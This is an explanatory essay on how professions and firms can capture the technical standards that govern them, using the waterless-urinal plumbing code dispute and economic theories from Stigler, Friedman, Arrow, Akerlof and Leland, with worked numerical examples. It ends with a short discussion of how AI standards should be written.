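# Regulatory capture of technical standards by the professions they govern

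## Standards, certificates and licences, and how they become binding

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated group uses its influence to steer rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Most writing on the subject concerns companies and the agencies that supervise them, but the same worry applies to professions, because doctors, engineers, accountants and plumbers write many of the technical rules for their own work and governments often enforce them.

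The Uniform Plumbing Code is a small example. According to the foreword in the State of California's *2010 Title 24, Part 5, California Plumbing Code* (2011), a committee of plumbing inspectors, plumbers and engineers drew up the code, and the International Association of Plumbing and Mechanical Officials (IAPMO) first adopted it in 1945. California made the code part of its own law. In 2003 Falcon Waterfree Technologies, a Los Angeles company selling a waterless urinal, found that nobody could legally install one in its home city, because the model code on which California's was based required urinals to flush with water, the Los Angeles Times' *No-Flush Device Is a No-Go at City Hall* reported.

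### Four instruments

A technical standard is a written specification of how people must make a product or carry out a process or assessment, or of what the result must achieve. The difference between "how" and "what" determined what happened to Falcon. A rule that urinals must flush with water is a method standard because it prescribes the means. A rule that urinals must keep odour and sewer gas out of the room would be an outcome standard, which leaves the means open. A waterless urinal necessarily breaks the first rule but might well satisfy the second.

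Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the word only for written assurance from an independent body, and the definition in NIST's *Certification* covers persons as well as products, processes and services. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, school or laboratory is competent to do its work. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces the international definition, which also requires impartiality and consistent operation.

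Licensing makes it illegal to do certain work without official permission. A person without a certificate, however, may still work unless a rule or customer requires one. Sociologists call it closure when the current members of an occupation set the criteria for entry.

Crane operation in the United States shows how standards, certificates, licences and legal requirements fit together. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes standards for cranes. Testing organisations examine operators and issue certificates. One of them, NCCER, claims in *Crane Operator, Rigger & Signal Person Certifications* that its programmes meet or exceed the ASME standards. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers to ensure that every operator holds a certificate or a licence. Where a state or local government issues its own licence, and the licensing programme meets OSHA's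 minimum requirements, operators must hold that licence to work there.

OSHA's *Operator Qualification and Certification* requires a nationally recognised agency to accredit organisations that test crane operators, with a new review every three years. OSHA does not evaluate or approve the testers, according to NCCER's *Crane, Rigger & Signal Person Certifications*, but relies on accreditors such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board. So the government lists the knowledge and skills that a test must cover and forbids untested people to operate cranes. Private bodies do much of the rest, including writing the questions and accrediting the testers, which gives them a good deal of say over how hard it is to become a crane operator.

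### Five routes to binding force

None of these private documents binds anyone by itself. According to a note to the international definition in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity does not, of itself, provide a contractual or legal guarantee. There are five common ways these documents become binding.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to cite it in law. The State of California's *California Plumbing Code* (2001) incorporated the 2000 edition of the Uniform Plumbing Code, with state amendments, and the state's *2022 Title 24, Part 5, California Plumbing Code* (2024) did the same with the 2021 edition. Citation can also stop cities from relaxing a rule. California cities may amend the code only if their version is at least as restrictive, so the Los Angeles council members who wanted to allow waterless urinals had no power to do so, according to the city attorneys.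 Falcon then had to persuade either the state or IAPMO.

A second route is the presumption of conformity. The law states a broad requirement, such as safety, and presumes that anyone who follows a recognised standard has met it. The European Union's harmonised standards work like this, including those planned under its AI Act. The standard is legally voluntary, but a company that proves compliance some other way must pay for the proof and risk the regulator disagreeing. Many companies will prefer the standard for that reason alone.

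Courts provide a third way for standards to become binding. In a negligence suit, the court asks what a reasonably careful person in the defendant's position would have done, and the trade's written standards are obvious evidence. Following them gives an engineer a good defence, while an engineer who ignored them will have to explain why. Judges still decide what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radio receivers, although the trade had not generally adopted them.

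Standards also gain force through purchasing and insurance conditions. ISO observes that contracts require certification in some industries and the law requires it in others. A hospital or government department can refuse bids from uncertified suppliers, and an insurer can charge them more or decline to cover them. A supplier whose main customers all demand the certificate has little more choice than one required by statute to hold it, even though no legislature has voted on the customers' demand.

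The fifth route is a liability shield, a statute that gives a defence to people who followed a standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes conform to a recognised framework. Unlike a presumption of conformity, which helps a company against its regulator, a shield helps it against people who say it harmed them. A lax standard can therefore do more harm when it carries a shield, because a person it failed to protect may also lose their claim.

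### Who captures the rules

The modern idea of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" as shorthand and allow that other groups, such as labour unions, can also capture regulation.

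That allowance matters here because three different parties might capture a technical standard. The familiar kind is capture by firms. In professional capture, an occupation benefits from rules on who may do the work and by what methods. In client capture, the organisations that pay a profession, or grant it access, control its judgements or its standards, so the professionals still sign the documents but sign what the client wants.

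The urinal dispute could have involved any of these kinds of capture. Julie Butcher, who led the union local that included the city's plumbing inspectors, suspected Falcon of using political influence to get around the rules. If the company had used such influence to get an unsanitary product approved, a firm would have captured the code. If plumbers kept out a safe product to protect their repair work, that was professional capture. Client capture would have required, for example, property developers pressing the engineers they hire to approve whatever was cheapest, which nobody seems to have alleged in Los Angeles.

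Professional and client capture often pull a standard in opposite directions. An occupation gains from rules that require more of its labour or keep rivals out, while a paying client usually gains from less demanding rules. Carpenter and Moss similarly distinguish capture that creates barriers to entry from "corrosive capture", which weakens rules or their enforcement. The direction is only a clue to who captured a standard, since a large client may also welcome a strict one that its smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

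### The test of Carpenter and Moss

According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who claims capture must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show they were wrong. They must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the group's interest, and that the group intended this shift and pursued it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

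Engstrom (2013) notes that arguments about capture depend on what policy would have looked like had it served the public, which is difficult to establish. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities or by the methods of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes legislative intent as one feasible benchmark. I think this works better for an agency carrying out a detailed statute than for a private standard, because a legislature that adopts several hundred pages written by a committee may have had no intent about a particular provision, such as one on urinals. Some statutes do state their aims, however, which makes the difference smaller.

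The test gives different results for the old plumbing rule, which required urinals to flush, and for the later defence of that rule. The old rule fails the test because nobody wrote it to exclude waterless urinals. Wired magazine, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Waterless Urinals* (2010), wrote, "Plumbing codes never contemplated a urinal without water." The rule did bring plumbers work, because flush valves break and plumbers repair them, but that was not its purpose.

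This is why a rule's benefit to the people who wrote it is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss note that a group can also profit from a rule by coincidence, by mistake, through bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of regulation that serves the public well. A rule that surgeons must train for years raises the income of trained surgeons and may also keep patients alive. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. Showing that a group wanted the rule is not enough either, since the group may have had little to do with its passage.

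The defence of the ban on waterless urinals looks more like regulatory capture. An IAPMO panel kept the ban in November 2005, a week after plumbers' unions condemned the urinals as unsanitary at a hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Keeps Ban on Flush-Free Urinals*. Yet the other two national plumbing codes already allowed them, as Building Design+Construction's *Barriers to the No-Flush Rush* reported, and a plumbing contractors' association had written one of those codes. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had installed a Falcon urinal in their own building and found no problem with odour or cleanliness. In Philadelphia, a plumbers' union said openly that it objected to 116 waterless urinals in a new office tower because its members would have less work.

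Several points count against the charge of capture. The Los Angeles unions denied that jobs were the issue. Opponents of waterless urinals in California included Communities for a Better Environment, which *Falcon Appeals IAPMO Decision Against Waterless Urinals In UPC* (Plumbing & Mechanical, 2006) describes as a consumer group. Staff must also change the urinals' cartridge or sealant every one to three months, and ordinary cleaning products can break down the seal. The engineer Julius Ballanco, in *Who controls the UPC and UMC*, thinks the union strongly influences the code without controlling it, and does not regard that influence as bad in itself. IAPMO says that its membership is diverse and changes the code by a two-thirds majority. Such a rule stops any one group from writing the code alone, but it also lets a minority of about a third keep an old provision in place.

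On this record, professional capture is plausible but unproven. The unions clearly opposed the waterless urinal, and there was a good case for allowing it, but the record doesn't show that their opposition changed the decision or that they knew they were working against the public. According to IAPMO (2008), California eventually accepted waterless urinals that met an ASME standard, were listed by a certification agency and had a water supply roughed in behind them. This settlement is equally ambiguous, because the extra pipe preserves work for plumbers but also lets the owner fit an ordinary urinal if the waterless one fails.

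Knowledge of wrongdoing is an especially awkward test to apply to a profession. Mike Massey, who ran a piping industry trust fund, called waterless urinals a step back from a century of progress in public health, and he may well have believed it. People who have spent their careers using water to make sanitation safe will tend to write rules that require it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar process, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions, but they still require a deliberate effort by those who benefit. They accept that so strict a test may miss real cases, but judge that false accusations are currently the more common error. Yackee (2022) gives some reason to agree in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*. Using 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, she argues that those who lose a policy fight are more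 likely to call the process captured.

Proving that capture has occurred does not settle what the remedy should be. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency, and weak when special interests have reduced but not eliminated the benefits of regulation. They expect weak capture to be much more common. A bad clause about urinals in a code that otherwise keeps sewage away from drinking water would be weak capture, and the sensible response would be to amend the clause.

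People still disagree about who really decides the content of a profession's standards, and whether the public would be safer if somebody else wrote them. Some argue that practitioners write the rules to protect their incomes and keep rivals out, and that outsiders should write them instead. Defenders of professional control reply that outsiders do not know enough to write rules that work, and that a profession's knowledge justifies its privileges. Others think both sides overlook the clients who pay professionals to judge them. In their view, if clients can choose, reward and dismiss these professionals, they will get the standards they want whether practitioners or outsiders write the rules.

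## The view that professions write standards to serve themselves

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing almost inevitably gives an occupation a monopoly at the public's expense. He used medicine as his main example because he thought the case for licensing was strongest there, but still concluded that nobody should need a licence to practise it.

Nine years later, Stigler (1971) proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that any industry or occupation with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. He argued that such groups don't simply request money because newcomers would crowd in to share a subsidy, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with those already in the field. A group may also use the state to suppress substitutes for its work. In an example that resembles the dispute over waterless urinals, Stigler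 noted that building trade unions had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

Sociologists reached a similar view by studying the professions. Magali Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), described how occupations work to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. An occupation first standardises its training, so that customers can recognise what its members sell, and then requires the resulting credential for entry. This restriction happens largely in universities, years before anyone applies for a licence.

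Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) focuses on each profession's jurisdiction, the set of tasks that others accept it is entitled to perform. Abbott argued that professions win and lose jurisdictions in competition with one another. Psychiatrists, for instance, took over much of the work on personal troubles that the clergy had once done. This account explains why a profession would care about a standard's technical details as well as its entry requirements, since those details can settle which profession's diagnosis is accepted.

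### How practitioners come to control a standard

Practitioners usually fill the committees that set standards for their own profession. According to Friedman, the pressure to license an occupation comes from its members and rarely from customers they have cheated. The same people then run the scheme, for the plausible reason that only practitioners can judge each other's competence. In a survey that Friedman relied on, the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn found in the 1950s that three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. Trade associations normally nominated the board members and sometimes appointed them directly, as the embalmers' association did in North Carolina and the dentists' association did in Alabama.

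A committee like this tends to define competence by its members' own training. In 1929, none of eighteen representative states required barbers to graduate from barber college. By the 1950s, states typically required at least a thousand hours of instruction, followed by an apprenticeship. One Maryland law, which the state's courts declared invalid, required the study of bacteriology and the histology of hair and skin. People who have taken such a course have reason to require it of others, since they may believe it made them competent and they don't have to take it again.

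The profession's next step is to write its own method into the standard. Friedman complained that laws against the unauthorised practice of medicine reserved for physicians many tasks that technicians could do perfectly well, although he admitted that he didn't know enough to list them fully. A rule that only a physician may test hearing is a method standard. An outcome standard would state the share of hearing defects a test must find, so a technician who found that share could comply. The committee can exclude technicians without mentioning them, by describing good practice as its members carry it out.

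The profession can then enforce the definition through its control over examinations and accreditation. In Friedman's account, almost every state required doctors to hold a licence, and only graduates of approved medical schools could apply for one. The list of approved schools nearly always matched that of a council of the American Medical Association (AMA). He thought this gave the profession more power than the licensing examination did, because a trained doctor who fails can try again or move to another state, while someone who never gets into medical school never reaches the examination. During the Depression, the council wrote to the schools that they were admitting more students than they could properly train. Within a year or two, every school had reduced its intake.

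The council also approved hospitals. A hospital needed interns, who generally had to work at an approved hospital to get their licences, so a hospital without approval could hardly operate. Friedman believed this was how the AMA held back prepaid group practice, in which patients pay a team of doctors a fixed sum in advance. Groups in the District of Columbia survived by winning an antitrust suit against the association.

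Lawyers had more difficulty persuading states to admit only graduates of approved schools to the bar. The American Bar Association approved almost no night schools, and many state legislators had graduated from such schools, so voting for the rule would have implied that they themselves were unqualified.

The cost of such standards falls mainly on rivals, who must retrain, hire credentialed staff or leave the market. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, use a model of one dominant firm and many small competitors to explain why this strategy can be attractive. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money at once and may never recover it, whereas a firm that raises their costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

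The strategy is profitable if it raises the dominant firm's price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a standard adds $20 to the rivals' cost of each job and $2 to the dominant firm's. If customers will buy nearly as much at a higher price, the price may rise by almost $20, leaving the firm almost $18 better off per job. If customers would rather go without, the price will barely rise and the firm may lose money from the standard.

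Unlike a dominant firm, a profession has members who compete with each other. But members who already hold a credential are in much the same position as a dominant firm towards outsiders who would have to acquire it. Chiropractors accused the AMA of this kind of exclusion in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, and North Carolina's dental board later tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

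Friedman regarded voluntary certification as far less dangerous than compulsory licensing because customers can still hire uncertified practitioners, and more of them will if certified practitioners admit too few newcomers and charge too much. He also warned that occupations press to turn certification into licensing, and gave accountancy as an example. In most states anyone could work as an accountant without being a certified public accountant, but many states had begun to reserve particular tasks for those with the title.

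### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

This account needs an explanation of why the public, which has far more votes, doesn't object. Friedman argues that people give much more attention to the one thing they produce than to the thousands of things they buy. A barber will go to the state capital to testify about barbering, but hardly any customer will. The people with the best reason to object, those who failed to get a licence, also go into other occupations and lose interest.

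Stigler adds that voters elect representatives, who decide on hundreds of matters at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies. The people who would have paid for those favours would each lose only a little from any one favour, and few would change their vote over it.

A simplified example shows how a credential rule can raise prices. Suppose organisations buy safety assessments, and demand follows P = 200 − Q, where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is the number sold each year. Each assessment costs $80,000 to carry out. Competition keeps the price at $80,000, so assessors sell 120 a year. A new rule then requires a credential, and the assessors who hold it can carry out only 60 assessments a year. The price rises to $140,000, and buyers want only 60 assessments a year at that price.

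| Thousands of dollars, except the first row | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments sold | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| Price | 80 | 140 | +60 |
| Practitioners' profit | 0 | 3,600 | +3,600 |
| Buyers' surplus | 7,200 | 1,800 | −5,400 |
| Profit plus surplus | 7,200 | 5,400 | −1,800 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the assessments are worth to buyers and what buyers pay. On a graph it is the triangle between the demand line and the price, and its area falls from 7,200 (half of 120 × 120) to 1,800 (half of 60 × 60). Of the 5,400 that buyers lose, 3,600 goes to practitioners in higher prices. Nobody receives the other 1,800 of the loss, which is the value, above cost, of the 60 assessments that no longer take place.

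If ten firms share the practitioners' gain, each receives $360,000 a year, enough to pay for a good deal of committee work, while each customer loses $5.40 if the buyers' loss eventually reaches a million of them.

The rule could still be worth having if it makes assessments better at protecting other people, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. To make up for the loss of $1,800,000, each of the 60 remaining assessments would have to prevent at least $30,000 of extra harm to others.

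The $30,000 is a minimum because it ignores whatever harm the 60 lost assessments used to prevent. If every assessment had previously spared others $20,000 of harm, each remaining one would need to prevent an extra $50,000. The calculation also treats the practitioners' gain as a transfer. If they had to spend all of it on courses and examinations to get the credential, society would lose the full 5,400, and the minimum would rise to $90,000. However, the example assumes that buyers value a credentialed assessment no more than any other. Defenders of professional control would dispute this, because buyers who cannot judge quality may gain a lot from a rule that guarantees it.

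### Stigler's test on licensed occupations

Stigler tested his theory on eleven occupations, including barbers, physicians and embalmers. For each one, he recorded the year each state first regulated entry. He then checked whether regulation came earlier where the occupation made up more of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members worked in large cities, which would make them easier to organise.

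Stigler found only weak support for his predictions. He tested two measures, size and concentration in cities, for eleven occupations. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but the others often had the opposite sign. He said that the results were not robust. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities had a clear effect and size did not. He blamed the weak results partly on crude data. For example, he used figures on barbers from 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

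Stigler found that states with large numbers of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. He also found that members of licensed professions worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones, and businesses have an incentive to oppose licensing. Both findings suggest that restrictions are harder to impose when the people paying for them can organise. In the worked example, a company that buys twenty assessments a year would face an extra bill of $1.2 million and would probably object.

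Licensing may still have served the public. City dwellers hire more strangers and know less about their reputations, so they may have needed licensing more. Farmers may have resisted the licensing of vets because they could already tell good vets from bad. The licensed professions also had higher incomes, but Stigler could only assume that they had earned more before licensing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the higher incomes or the licensing came first.

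### Capture without bad faith

Friedman did not accuse medical leaders of deliberately limiting entry to raise their own incomes. He called their concern for quality a rationalisation rather than the underlying reason for restriction, but he thought it comforting enough to lead many well-meaning physicians to go along with policies they would otherwise reject. He described a meeting of lawyers where a colleague of his asked whether it would be absurd for the car industry to forbid any car below the standard of a Cadillac. An audience member approved of the comparison and replied that the country could not afford anything less than Cadillac lawyers. Friedman thought the mistake was to compare an excellent service with a mediocre one and forget that some people would end up with none.

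Kwak (2014), a legal scholar, gives a fuller account of how sincere people come to favour a group's interests. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, he tries to explain why American financial regulators had adopted so many of the banks' views before the crisis of 2007–2009. He argues that regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, participants took a trivia quiz and some were labelled "stars". The researchers had in fact assigned the labels more or less at random, yet the stars got better offers in a later bargaining game.

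Kwak expects this cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people they regulate and mix with them, when the industry has prestige or a social purpose that regulators share, and when the issues are technically complex. He was writing about banks and government agencies, but a professional standards committee fits the description even better. Its members have often trained at similar schools and worked together, and the officials who review their draft may hold the same degree. They may never have seen another method used well. Such a group can see a rival method as incompetence and feel a duty to the public to reject it.

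This kind of influence can also be harder to undo than bribery. Kwak points out that a self-interested regulator would accept a better offer from the other side, but people who have absorbed a group's ideas may not know where their beliefs came from.

Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the difficult part was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded that its effects are hard to identify, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations. Cultural capture also does not always meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture. Kwak presents it as one way capture can happen, and as a source of influence even where no one can say which policy the public interest requires.

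### Separating self-interest from honest agreement

Surgeons agree that surgeons should wash their hands, and nobody calls that a cartel. So agreement among practitioners reveals little about their reasons.

Friedman looked for requirements that had nothing to do with competence. The AMA's council had recommended that states admit only citizens to medical practice, and he could not see how citizenship affected medical performance. The same complaint about attempts to require candidates to take the examination in English is less convincing, since doctors have to understand their patients.

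The timing of stricter standards can also suggest self-interest. Many physicians fled Germany and Austria after Hitler came to power in 1933, yet the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained physicians to practice in the five years after as in the five years before. Friedman attributed this to a sharp tightening of the requirements for foreigners. An honest board might well have been cautious about unfamiliar degrees, but self-interest is the likelier explanation if standards rise when competitors arrive and not when patients are harmed.

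It would also help to know whether existing members must meet a new requirement. If they exempt themselves, they presumably don't think people without the new training are dangerous, although they may only be sparing colleagues close to retirement. Agreement from experts with no income at stake counts in a rule's favour, but less so if they trained in the same tradition, because Kwak's mechanisms would then affect them too.

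Better evidence would come from having assessors who don't know which method produced which result check how many defects each method found and at what cost. If the established method does clearly better, there is a good case for the standard whatever the committee's motives were. If a rival does equally well and the committee still refuses to allow it, the claim of honest agreement is much harder to defend. A committee confident in its own method could also let rivals try to meet an outcome standard instead.

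Friedman and Stigler make few comparisons like these, and this is the main weakness of their case. They explain why an occupation would seek restrictions, but practitioners can gain from useful restrictions as well as harmful ones. In the worked example, the answer depends on whether the remaining assessments each prevent an extra $30,000 of harm, which we can't work out from practitioners' incentives. The theory also has trouble explaining why there aren't far more licensing laws, which Friedman himself described as the real puzzle, given producers' political advantages.

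Friedman argued that medical licensing had lowered the quality of care as well as its quantity. He reasoned that with fewer doctors, more people would get treatment from someone untrained or none at all, so licensing can't be judged only by the care that licensed doctors provide. He added that licensing discouraged unorthodox research, and that doctors hesitated to testify against colleagues in malpractice suits for fear of losing access to approved hospitals. These effects are plausible, but his chapter doesn't compare patients' health with and without licensing. He speculated that, without licensing, large medical groups would build reputations for quality much as department stores do. Gellhorn, who supplied much of his evidence, thought that licensing had gone much too far but still served real purposes, and wanted to reform its procedures.

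Friedman's case for certification is also weakest where safety standards matter most. He argued that customers who knowingly hire an uncertified practitioner have no grounds for complaint. But he accepted that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic among people who had never hired him, and that everyone might agree to restrict practice to prevent it. Voluntary certification does little to protect people living below a dam if the dam's owner can hire a cheaper, uncertified inspector.

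## The view that sound standards need professional control

Friedman's argument for voluntary certificates works best when customers can tell what they are getting. Defenders of professional control argue that customers who can't judge the work, sometimes even after paying for it, need someone to guarantee its quality. They say that only practitioners know enough to set the standard. Economists have given good reasons to think that customers' inability to judge quality can justify a standard, but it is harder to show that practitioners should control it.

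### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, traced most of medicine's unusual customs to uncertainty. People learn which bread they like by buying it every week, but few have the same serious illness often enough to compare treatments. They can't try an operation before having it. Patients are largely buying the doctor's knowledge, and a patient who knew enough to value it properly would already have it.

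In principle, patients could pay doctors according to how much the treatment helped, with insurers carrying the risk. They would then not need to judge a doctor's skill. Without such insurance, patients let the doctor choose the treatment, trusting the doctor to put their welfare first. Arrow thought this reliance on trust explained why doctors avoided advertising and open price competition, behavior that might otherwise suggest a cartel.

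Arrow explained licensing in the same way. He found it much more plausible that strict entry requirements were meant to reduce patients' uncertainty about quality than that a monopoly was trying to raise its income. Existing physicians no doubt liked the restrictions, but he thought the public pressure needed to achieve them must have had deeper causes. A year earlier, Friedman had attributed that pressure to practitioners. Arrow didn't refute Friedman's claim, because he inferred his own answer from the nature of medical care and not from the history of licensing campaigns.

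Arrow also conceded that licensing has several faults. Licensing laws make expensive physicians do work that needs only a small fraction of their training. A single licence for all of medicine demands too much for minor tasks and perhaps too little for complicated specialist ones. It also guarantees only that doctors were once trained, not that they have kept up. In his view, whether a government should license an occupation, certify it or leave it alone depends on how hard consumers find it to choose unaided and how serious their mistakes would be.

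Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can destroy a market even when every sale would benefit both sides. His main example was used cars. Suppose cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If the price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners of the better cars stop selling and the average drops again. The same happens at every price, so no car sells.

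Akerlof listed licensing among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains. Hidden quality alone therefore does not justify a licence, because one of the other institutions may solve the problem more cheaply. He also warned that such institutions can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

### A worked example of hidden quality

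Careless safety assessments could drive out careful ones, as bad used cars can drive out good ones, if buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose that 50 careful assessors and 50 careless ones compete for 40 buyers, and each can do one assessment a year. A careful assessment costs $100,000 to carry out and is worth $130,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000.

Buyers can't tell careful assessors from careless ones, so they will pay at most the average value, 90. Careful assessors would lose at least 10 on every job, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only careless assessors remain, and will pay no more than 50. Each assessment produces a surplus of 10, its value minus its cost.

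A minimum standard that careless assessors can't meet brings the careful ones back, because buyers now know that anyone still in business is careful. The surplus on each assessment rises from 10 to 30.

Suppose 20 of the careful assessors hold an advanced qualification, which makes their work worth 135 at no extra cost. They sit on the standards committee and make the qualification compulsory. Quality improves, but 40 buyers now compete for 20 assessors and bid the price up to 135. The table assumes that competition keeps the price at cost whenever assessors outnumber buyers.

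| Thousands of dollars, except the first column of figures | Assessments | Buyers' surplus | Practitioners' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Minimum standard | 40 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Stricter standard | 20 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

The stricter standard is still better than none. But it wipes out the buyers' gain, and half the buyers go without an assessment altogether.

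These results depend on the numbers. If 70 per cent of assessors were careful, the average assessment would be worth 106, and buyers could pay enough to keep the careful ones without any rule. The minimum standard is worth having only if it costs less than 20 per assessment to run. A reliable voluntary certificate would work just as well here, because buyers who could recognise careful assessors would choose them. It would work less well where the assessment mainly protects people other than the buyer, as with the dam inspection.

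### Leland on the level of the standard

Hayne Leland extended Akerlof's reasoning to licensing in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). As the blog Healthcare Economist summarises his model, practitioners' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the better ones could earn more in other work. Since buyers see only average quality, all practitioners receive the same price, and the best ones leave. If everyone above 0.6 leaves, average quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

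If the government bans practitioners with quality below 0.2, the average among those who remain rises to 0.4. Buyers are then willing to pay more, which draws some better practitioners back. But the ban also removes a third of the existing supply, so society gains only if the improvement in quality is worth more than the lost services.

Minimum standards are most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and better quality costs little more to provide. According to Healthcare Economist, medicine probably fits this description, except that good care is expensive to provide. Leland claimed only that minimum standards help in a number of cases, and that they are not generally the best possible solution.

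Other economists have narrowed the claim further. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed that hidden quality generally creates a lemons problem, but he found that licensing is not always desirable if suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by staying in the market) are decreasing. According to Simmons (2018), the Stanford economist Jonathan Berk began a study of licensing more or less assuming that it protects consumers. But in the model he helped develop, standards for a scarce skill in great demand leave consumers worse off and mainly benefit producers.

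Leland then concluded that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high. As the last row of the table shows, practitioners gain from scarcity and bear none of the loss to buyers who go without. The sums can be large. An FTC report estimated that restrictions on dentists' use of auxiliary staff cost American consumers about $700 million in a single year.

According to Healthcare Economist, Leland's model allows for a profession to set standards too high or too low. A standard could be too low because practitioners profit from quality only when it raises the price, and the price depends on the least eager buyer. If other buyers care much more about quality, practitioners may have little reason to provide it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, an economic analysis of sellers who choose how to test their own assets, also suggests that standards can be too low. Such sellers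 tend to prefer simple pass/fail tests, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

Friedman and Stigler were right that practitioners profit from keeping people out, but Leland's result shows that a rule that does so can also leave buyers far better off, as the minimum standard does in the table. Defenders of professional control can use this result to justify having a standard, but not to justify letting the profession choose its level, since the same practitioners who know how to write a good test would gain from setting the pass mark too high.

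### Freidson's third way of organising work

The sociologist Eliot Freidson offered a broader defence in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001). Customers direct work in a market, and managers direct it in a bureaucracy. Freidson described professionalism as an alternative in which the occupation itself decides who may do the work, trains them and judges the results. He thought this suited work that requires discretion, such as treating a patient with several illnesses when the usual drug for one worsens another. A manager who counts appointments, or a customer who demands a particular drug, could easily make the treatment worse.

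Freidson accepted that this arrangement requires shelter from competition. In return, he argued, professionals can develop knowledge that has no immediate commercial use, and can refuse an employer or client for the sake of a larger purpose, such as health or justice. That is a reason for professionals to make decisions as well as give advice, but only if they can afford to refuse, which may not be true of an assessor with one large client.

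The argument also applies better to individual judgement than to written standards. A detailed method standard limits a doctor's discretion at the bedside, even if other doctors wrote it. Freidson himself observed in the 1980s that an elite within medicine was increasingly setting rules for ordinary practitioners. So a profession can control its standards while most of its members have little control over their own work.

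### What outsiders do not know

Someone who doesn't know the work may be unable to write a usable rule for it. Few legislators could have specified how thick a boiler's plates must be, as American engineers did in the boiler code. An official without that knowledge can require boilers to be "adequately strong", which gives the manufacturer almost no guidance, or can copy current practice into law, where it may stay long after practice has improved.

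Mueller and Yoo (2025) make this case for artificial intelligence in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They want private bodies to write most AI standards through open procedures, while the government enforces companies' commitments and polices anticompetitive behaviour. They doubt that regulators can ever match the industry's expertise, because private employers may pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Hiring a few generalists wouldn't be enough either, since testing a medical diagnostic system takes different knowledge from testing a self-driving car.

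They also argue that laws go out of date too quickly. European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act, assuming that each system would serve a particular use, and had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A California bill, SB 1047, would have used a threshold of 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computation, and some commentators said the California threshold would already have been obsolete.

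This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both measures allowed the threshold to be changed, although Mueller and Yoo expect the formal process to be slow. Analysts also disputed the estimates of DeepSeek's costs. Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine developers being caught off guard by their own advances, but a rival's advances can surprise them, and DeepSeek surprised many people in the industry.

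Mueller and Yoo argue that AI risks, unlike air pollution, often can't be reduced to simple measurements. That would limit the use of outcome standards, which might otherwise avoid the problem because officials would only need to know what result they wanted. If they are right, many AI standards will have to prescribe methods, and the people who write them will have more opportunity to favour the methods they already use.

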